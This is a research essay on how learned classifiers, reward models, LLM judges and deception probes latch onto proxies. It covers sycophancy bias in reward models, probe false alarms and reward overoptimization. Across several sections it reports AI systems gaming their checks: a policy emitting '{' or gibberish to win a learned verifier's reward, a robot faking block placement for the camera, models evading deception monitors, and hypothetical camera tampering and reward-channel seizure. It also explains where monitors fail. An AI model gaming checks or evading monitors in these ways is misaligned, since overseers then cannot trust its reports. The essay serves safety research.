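*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a student can beat its teacher. In one of the paper's simplified models, the student learns the easy features from the teacher's labels and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

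Proxies can undo a student model's advantage over the weaker teacher that labels its training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied datasets where a proxy is misleading in a minority of cases, like the birds on unusual backgrounds in Waterbirds. They proved, for a simplified regression model, that a student with enough data always beats the teacher if such cases are equally common in the teacher's own labelled data and in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited data, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

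Experiments on Waterbirds and other image datasets supported the theory. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about improved the results without needing labels for the proxy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also found that students usually made less use of their own abilities when the teacher's training data came from a different distribution.

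### Reward models that credit length and agreement

A reward model is a classifier of which answer people prefer. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, and then use its scores to train a chatbot. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

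If the model adds one point to every long answer, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer a long answer to an otherwise equal short one. That prediction may match what people choose and still be a poor guide to which answer is right.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of quality from that of several proxies in five reward models. To test for length, they wrote three answers to school maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer almost three times as long. A model that judges only correctness should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

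None of the five models ignored the length of an answer. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones penalised long answers, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove the bias towards length, which seems to have created the opposite bias.

Hedging also lowered an answer's score. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to hide its uncertainty.

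The test for agreement used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. The researchers then added the user's answer to the question. The table shows how often each reward model scored the user's answer highest.

| Reward model | User's answer is wrong | User's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
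| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, a model would agree with users 0% of the time when they are wrong and 100% of the time when they are right. The DeBERTa model agreed about equally often in both cases. The newer models agreed more often with users who were right, but still agreed with a mistaken user on about a quarter to more than half of the questions. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, because a user's opinion is evidence and could change the model's answer where it had only narrowly preferred the right one. The test does not show how many of the questions were that close.

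Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each proxy from the models. For length, they subtracted the average internal activations for short answers from those for long ones, which gives a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and option order, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%. It did not work for agreement, because any change that made the models agree less with mistaken users also had unwanted effects, such as making them agree less with users who were right. Agreement therefore seems hard to separate from information that the models need.

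Other researchers create the proxy themselves, so they know what the model could have learned. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the phrase "Yes, you are right" was correlated with correct answers in the training data. When the researchers weakened this correlation in the test data, a small reward model had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, slightly below the 49% of a model that scored answers at random. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the proxy was a prefix. At test time, the researchers added it to both preferred and rejected answers, so it no longer distinguished them. A standard reward model trained with the prefix was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without it, and 5.8 points less accurate on data from other sources.

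Formatting can serve as a proxy too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style cues, including the numbers of characters and paragraph breaks. Fein and colleagues found that scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing.

Correcting one proxy may strengthen another, because several of them correlate with quality and with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies agreement and expressed confidence as the features most likely to gain influence when developers penalise length. It also cites a result in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Length is part of what makes some answers good, so removing its influence entirely discards useful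 information.

### Whether the bias is already in the labels

A reward model may favor agreement with the user because it failed to learn the target concept, or because the people who labeled its training data preferred agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence for the second explanation. Whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of human preferences, and preference data also lean slightly towards longer answers.

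If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement can predict their labels better than any simple proxy guess. It then meets the fallback argument's standard but still gives high scores to false answers. To find out whether the model has learned a proxy or the error comes from the labels, researchers need answers they can check independently, as in the maths problems, and people's choices between the same answers. The model has learned a proxy if it scores the false answer higher and people do not prefer that answer, but if people prefer it too, the error comes from the labels.

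*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar test, using sampled replies to users who hold a misconception. For a substantial share of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. This happened across different kinds of reward model. On those prompts, training a chatbot on the scores would push it to confirm the error.

### Language models as judges

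Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to judge answers. They can describe the target concept to the model in words, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows that this does not rule out a proxy. The researchers collected preferences from Gemma, a Google language model instructed to follow written principles that explicitly discouraged flattery. They then fitted a reward model to those preferences, with a separate weight for each kind of behaviour. The weight on flattery was positive, which means that Gemma's choices still favoured it.

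To measure the effect, the researchers had the reward model rate the same poem, argument or mathematical solution twice, once when the user claimed to like it and once when the user claimed to dislike it. Since the content did not change, any difference in the rating came from the user's stated opinion. A larger penalty on flattery substantially reduced the difference. The penalty was possible because the reward model included flattery as a separate feature, which required someone to know about the proxy in advance.

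Small choices about the judge can also change a result. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had different judges score the same model outputs for harmful or hostile attitudes. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

A judge model can agree closely with people and still measure something other than the intended concept. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement between its judge and human ratings. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt never gave the model the fact it was supposed to be hiding. In one, a client asks the model to present a donation certificate to the tax authority. The judge is told that the certificate is false, but the model is not, so a model that presents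 it may have no intention to deceive.

### Probes for truth, deception and harm

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Safety researchers hope probes can detect a lie even when the text looks innocent, because the model may represent the truth internally. But a probe may instead learn some other difference between the honest and dishonest examples in its training data.

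Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on cases where a model produced a false or misleading statement without deceiving anyone. In one, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In others, it was sarcastic or played a game whose rules required wrong answers. Both probes raised false alarms on these cases 87% to 100% of the time.

Falsehood alone does not explain the pattern, because the false alarm rate stayed below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a character's lie. The probes also gave very different results when the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs. A probe trained on role-play raised a false alarm 96% of the time, while one trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did so 4% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes responded to role-play, factual errors or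 the general subject of deception. They tested probes on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and do not claim that every probe has the same fault.

Testing a probe on new subjects is not enough to reveal such a fault. In *Rift* (2026), the researchers trained a probe on honest answers and lies about twelve facts in one field, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. It separated lies from honest answers perfectly in every combination. But all the lies shared a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A stricter test would train the probe on one form of lying and test it on another.

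Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of training prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. Their best single probe raised the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the X-ray networks, by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. "Deception" may therefore cover several concepts that need different probes.

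When a probe fails, the model may still represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews cases in which a probe failed outside its training context but another probe could still read the information. In one case, by Kumar, a change in writing style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance. Training probes on examples in varied styles restored near-perfect detection. Similarly, networks trained on Waterbirds recognised the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The remedy is also similar, and it again depends on knowing which feature to vary.

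Probes for harmful requests have drawn the same criticism. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *False Sense of Security*, on why probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise. Results on harmful actions are more mixed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026) tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands with a probe trained only on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe reached an AUC of 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version, which suggests that larger models represent something more general that a probe can find when trained on a very easy task.

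Methods that used the commands themselves, without labels, did worse when harmful cases were rare, and none exceeded 0.75 when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe. A detector of important changes would have to find these rare cases.

### The strongest feature wins, whatever the question

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset contains an obvious feature that has nothing to do with the truth. One of their methods shows how such a feature can take over. It uses no labels, and works in three steps:

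1. It takes a question such as "Is this solution correct?" and records the model's activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. It searches for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores.
3. It treats that direction as a measure of truth.

Truth fits this description, because if "Yes" is true then "No" is false. But any other property that a statement either has or lacks also fits, including agreement with someone mentioned in the prompt.

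The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and added a character who agreed with one solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The character's opinion did not correlate with correctness, so it had no value as a proxy on this dataset. The methods seem to have tracked it because it was prominent inside the model.

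Changing the question in the prompt often did not help. For a set of political statements, the prompt asked about either the speaker's political leaning or factual accuracy. All the methods tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and nearly all still matched political leaning better than the facts when the prompt asked about accuracy. Many methods also assigned about the same confidence to political value judgements as to maths.

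*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse failure, in which the target is not prominent enough. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The method, which uses no labels, could not find this preference. Labels would reveal it, but the model can also learn the labelers' habits from them.

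### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this danger in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond on a pedestal in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan could make the video look good by putting a fake diamond on the pedestal or by tampering with the camera.

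The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera will show. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an additional output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can label the simple cases, where they understand everything that happened. The researchers hope that a reporter trained on these labels will also answer correctly in cases too complicated for people to follow.

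Two very different reporters would fit these labels:

- The direct translator looks up where the predictor represents the diamond to be, and puts the answer into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

In the simple cases, people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a plan fools the viewer. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

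Under the compression account, labelling mistakes can change which reporter is chosen. If every label is correct, the reporter with the shorter description is chosen. Now suppose that people make predictable mistakes on 5% of the questions. The human simulator can predict these mistakes. The direct translator can't, so it does best by giving its own answer a probability of 95%, and it then needs an average of 0.29 extra bits per question to encode the labels. Even if the human simulator itself takes 10,000 bits more to describe, it has the shorter total description after about 35,000 questions. Christiano and colleagues likewise note that any human mistake in the labels favours the human simulator.

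The commenter on Arbital wanted a system to learn to predict whether a human would call a change problematic. A human simulator would do this perfectly, far better than the proxy guess, but would still approve a change whose harm the human could not see. Pretraining does not remove this problem and could make it worse, because a language model learns a lot about what people believe from its training text.

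### Models that learn from known errors

Researchers can find out which kind of reporter training produces by training a model on labels with known errors and checking whether it repeats those errors. Burns and colleagues could do this because they had the correct answers to the questions their weak supervisors labelled.

The strong models did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must have repeated its mistakes on at least 15% of the questions. Copying also grew during training. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the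 gap on the language datasets, but identifying that moment requires correct labels.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. In preliminary tests with artificial errors, students also recovered more of the gap when the errors were harder to imitate. This fits the compression account, in which a complicated pattern of mistakes is worth learning only when there is a lot of data.

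Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make imitation look less likely than it will be with human supervisors. A strong model gains little from representing a small model's peculiar mistakes, but future models will probably represent human behaviour well. Canavan and colleagues' results support this concern, since a character's opinion disrupted their methods far more than punctuation or tense did.

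Probes could help if the truth remains readable inside a model that has learned to give false answers. The evidence reviewed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* is mixed. In one 2026 experiment, after reinforcement learning, deception probes still worked on the kind of data they had been trained on but got worse on other kinds. Other work found that rewarding a model for deception can weaken probes, and Gupta and Jenner's monitors became highly vulnerable once a model earned rewards for evading them. A probe is thus most reliable in the setting its labels came from, but people cannot supply correct labels for the cases that the human simulator gets wrong.

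## Do predictions that are no worse give decisions that are no worse?

Predictions that are no worse on average can still give worse decisions. A classifier may beat the proxy guess on log loss and yet lead people to make more harmful mistakes, given the stakes of their decisions. Good probabilities help only to the extent that people can act on them, and the probabilities can become badly wrong once a planner searches for actions that the classifier scores as safe.

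### When a 1% risk justifies a check

Suppose people can check a change before it happens, and a check always shows whether the change is important. Let c be the cost of a check, H the harm from letting an important change through, and p the probability that the change is important. Skipping the check carries an expected harm of p · H, so people should check when:

p · H > c

Equivalently, they should check every change whose probability of being important is above c/H. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this threshold is the best one for a calibrated classifier. If H is 200 times c, the threshold is 0.5%. A big change with a 1% chance of being important then has an expected harm of 2c, so it is worth checking. The fallback argument is strongest here, because a learner can justify caution about big changes without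 knowing which of them are important.

But the argument shows only that the total loss will be no higher. The table compares the losses, measured in checks, from decisions based on three predictors from the running example. The location classifier assigns a probability of 1.8% to each of the 500 changes in the laboratory, nine of which are important, and 0.02% to every other change.

| Harm from one miss | Constant guess | Proxy guess | Location classifier |
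|---|---|---|---|
| 200 checks | 2,200 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 1,000 checks | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The location classifier has a lower log loss than the proxy guess (92 bits against 95), and it leads to better decisions when a miss is as bad as 200 checks. The proxy guess leads to better decisions when a miss is as bad as 1,000 checks, because people who follow it miss one important change instead of two.

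Flores and colleagues explain that log loss is a weighted sum of the losses from bad decisions over every possible ratio of c to H, so a predictor can score better overall and still lead to worse decisions at the one ratio that applies. Squared error weights all ratios between 0 and 1 equally, so ratios below 1% get only 1% of the weight. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores and colleagues propose scores that average only over the ratios that people consider plausible.

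Calibration gives a firmer guarantee. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts never does worse than someone who is given only the overall base rate, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025). *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) adds that such forecasts are trustworthy for every decision-maker and task. By the same reasoning, if a classifier is calibrated separately on big changes and on small ones, acting on it is never worse than acting on the proxy guess, at any ratio of harm to cost. The location classifier is not calibrated in this way, because its forecasts for big changes are much too low on average.

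Most of the excess loss from decisions can remain even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides this loss into miscalibration and grouping, which arises when unlike cases get the same score. In the running example, a perfect classifier would need only eleven checks. If a miss is as bad as 200 checks, the proxy guess leads to a loss equal to 1,200 checks. All of the difference comes from grouping, because ten important changes get the same 1% score as 990 harmless ones.

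### What ten checkers can reach

The threshold rule assumes that people can make as many checks as it recommends. The reply on Arbital denied this. In its example, ten checkers can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, so the team can do 40 detailed and 400 quick checks a day. If the system detects a catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th on the list of things to look at, the team will miss it.

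Suppose the 1,000 big changes all arrive on one day, and the classifier gives each of them 1%. With identical scores, the team checks in random order. On average, its 400 quick checks reach four of the ten important changes, and its 40 detailed checks reach 0.4. The chance that the quick checks reach all ten is about 1 in 10,000.

The proxy has still helped a good deal. With the constant guess, the team would spread its 400 checks over all 10,000 changes and reach 0.44 important ones on average. But reaching four out of ten important changes is not enough if a single miss could be a disaster. How much the shortfall matters also depends on how fast changes arrive, since the same team could check every big change in two and a half days.

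The objection also applies to a hand-written measure of impact, because if it flags the same 1,000 changes, the team has the same queue. Yudkowsky's page suggested that such a measure could alert operators to all large effects, sorted by size. Sorting would help if the largest changes were the most likely to be important, but a learner that can compute size could sort them the same way.

Someone defending the commenter's view could respond in three ways, each with a drawback. One is to rank the changes within the group. Suppose that nine of the ten important big changes are among the 50 big changes in the laboratory. A classifier that uses both size and location would put those 50 first, and the team's 400 quick checks would then reach 9.4 of the ten on average. But this works only if the learner has learned more than the proxy, and the fallback argument is about learners that may not have.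 According to the reply on Arbital, there would be a huge number of false positives precisely because the system would lack the information to tell the difference.

Another response is to check more changes. Twenty-five checkers could quickly check all 1,000 big changes in a day. Research on public services has compared more screening with better prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) set out the theory, and *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applied it to agencies that can screen only some of the people who may need help. Under the 2025 paper's rule, an agency should screen more if the gain from slightly more screening, divided by the gain from slightly better prediction, is higher than the ratio of their costs. More screening usually gained more, both in the paper's model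 and in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction gained more when the predictor explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

The proxy guess in the running example removes less than 1% of the squared error, so it is close to the first of those extremes, which suggests that better ranking would help a lot. The comparison is loose because the theory assumes a bell-shaped outcome, such as the logarithm of income, whereas important changes are rare yes-or-no events.

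The third response is for the system not to act while it is uncertain. If it makes only the big changes that the team has checked, it drops the other 600. This prevents the harm from all ten important big changes, but it also rules out about 594 harmless ones. For a system that paints cars, the loss may be small. For one meant to cure a disease, the useful plans may be big changes, so a system that drops them all is safe but does little.

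### When a planner does the choosing

All these figures are based on a fixed mix of changes. A planner instead compares many actions and picks one, and its choice can depend on things the classifier ignores.

Suppose a planner may carry out only small changes, and the classifier gives each of them a 0.01% chance of being important. One of the 9,000 small changes is important. Suppose also that this change would accomplish the planner's task better than any other, because the same hidden leverage makes it both effective and harmful. The planner examines a random sample of the small changes and picks the most effective one in the sample.

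| Small changes the planner compares | Classifier's output for its choice | Chance that its choice is important |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 900 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

The classifier is just as accurate in the last row as in the first. It is right about 8,999 of the 9,000 small changes, but the planner finds the exception. The classifier's output of 0.01% is correct when all we know about a change is that it is small, but too low when a thorough planner chose the change. If effectiveness were unrelated to importance, the chance that the chosen change is important would stay at 0.01% however long the planner searched. The danger therefore depends on whether the features that make a plan work also make it harmful in ways the classifier cannot detect.

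A planner can also search directly for the best score. Suppose each plan's score is its true value X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the plan with the highest score then has a true advantage of:

advantage in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a plan that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better. The search is still useful, since a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this model as a baseline and found that real learned scores behave worse.

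### Optimising against learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model optimises the score that a reward model gives its answers. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used its scores, called "gold" scores, to label the training data for smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

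The researchers applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to earn higher scores. Both raised the gold score at first and later lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score fitted the formula:

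R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance at any size. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

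More recent work has quantified how much the data help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory and experiments suggest that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min{log M, K})

Optimising harder helps only until K, the permitted KL divergence, reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going further risks a decline. Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons helps only a little. Ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. The functional form also fitted well when a third of the labels were wrong, but it has not yet been tested on human preferences.

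One theoretical result also supports the Arbital commenter. If the reward model scores every answer at its true expected value given the data, the answer that the search picks is on average exactly as good as its score, because the scores already account for uncertainty. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore occurs because actual learners are not ideal. The result assumes that which answers are available doesn't depend on their true value. The planner in the table breaks this assumption if it screens the changes for effectiveness before the classifier scores them.

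*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, whether people wrote the objective by hand or a system learned it from data. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An agent that acts at random is safe because it lacks the competence to do much damage. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

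Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes, which resembles the peak in the reward-model experiments. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they describe catastrophe as undoing the benefits of past human activity. Their theorems cover agents that maximise the imperfect objective itself, so they do not directly cover a system that does a limited task and uses a classifier only to veto plans.

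### Learned and hand-written checks under the same pressure

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that put learned and hand-written checks under the same pressure. The checks were programs that decide whether a language model's answer to a maths problem matches the known correct answer. More than 99% of the answers that the hand-written rules accepted were correct. But the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unfamiliar format, and the share of correct answers they rejected grew as the language models became stronger.

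The researchers then had a small language model reconsider the answers that the rules rejected, and used the combined verdicts as rewards in training.

| Check used in training | Best average score on maths tests |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules plus a general language model | 57.3% |
| Rules plus a language model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning made the learned check more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But during training, rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while the share of truly correct answers fell. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, which the check accepted. Huang and colleagues found that the general model was also easy to fool with such tricks, and suggest that the model trained against it was too weak to find them.

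This supports the worry about learned checks, but one learned check gave rewards that stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the true ones throughout training. It gave a verdict directly instead of first writing out its reasoning, so the form of a learned check may matter as much as the fact that it is learned. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong learned check becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify, which is where rules most often reject correct answers.

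The rules in these experiments could compare each answer with a known correct one, an advantage that no measure of impact has. Hand-written impact measures have loopholes. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews several, including one in measures that penalise an agent for gaining power. The agent can build a second agent that the penalty does not cover, or persuade a person to act on its behalf.

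### Would a specified measure generalise better?

The case for a specified measure depends on how concepts extend to new situations. Arbital's *Correlated coverage* describes a hypothetical system that decides 1,000 issues the way people want. If those issues depend on twelve separate aspects of human values and the next issue depends on a thirteenth, success on the first 1,000 gives no assurance about the next. But if "avoid unnecessarily large effects" has a simple core, a system that handles many cases correctly has probably learned that core and will handle the rest.

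This is an argument for choosing a simple concept, which people could teach by training or by writing it down. Yudkowsky allowed for both. The commenter's side can accept much of this argument, since a learner could pick up a measure of impact while learning to predict which changes people would object to. Christiano thought that which parts of the problem would be hard to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that people might learn the answer only when a mistake was already fatal.

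As a compromise, Naiff and Goel propose training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact instead of ratings of good and bad. They expect impact to be easier to learn. People who disagree about whether an invasion is justified can still agree that it is a large change. A classifier that overestimates impact also makes the system less useful but not dangerous. In the running example, this would mean labelling size directly, with 1,000 positive examples instead of eleven. But they warn that a system may learn to manipulate this check and exploit its errors, so labelling an easier concept does not remove the problem of selection.

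### The burrito and the judge

The same disagreement appears in the exchange about the AI system that has to make a safe burrito. Christiano distinguished two cases. In the first, which Christiano felt hopeless about, people show the system examples and hope that it extends the concept "burrito" as they intended. In the second, a burrito is by definition whatever a particular judge would call a burrito, given enough time. Christiano's argument that a system need only learn "definitely a burrito" applies to the second case.

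Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that nobody could corrupt. The system might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, or add a poison that the judge's builders did not know about. A commenter in the discussion described a mild real case. Researchers trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked in the camera images as if it were inside. Giving the robot the positions of its joints fixed the problem.

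Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the system should maximise. The proposal under discussion was to teach it a deliberately narrow concept of a burrito, covering few objects beyond the examples. Christiano (2016) suggested that the system should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. This is close to the ideal learner in the theory of reward optimisation, whose scores allow for its uncertainty. Yudkowsky doubted that this was equivalent to teaching a narrow concept. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the most probable burrito might be one with freshness taken to a strange extreme, or an object whose appearance made the judge certain for no good reason. He granted that a system with enough hypotheses might avoid such extremes, but thought that building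 in caution directly might be easier for systems only somewhat beyond human ability.

For Christiano, the main question was how strong the judge has to be. Building one looks hard if it must be extremely powerful, but the prospects are much better if it need only be somewhat more capable than the system it judges. Evaluating a random 1% of the system's actions could be enough to train the system. The judge could then use 50 times as much computing power on each evaluation as the system used on the action, and its total use would still be only half the system's.

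That arithmetic works for training, where a random sample gives a fair estimate of average performance, but not for stopping individual disasters, because a judge that looks at 1% of actions lets 99% of the harmful ones through. Christiano also thought that asking the judge to rate the burrito would not be enough, since the system might find a deception that the judge had not considered. He thought the biggest open problem for the approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.
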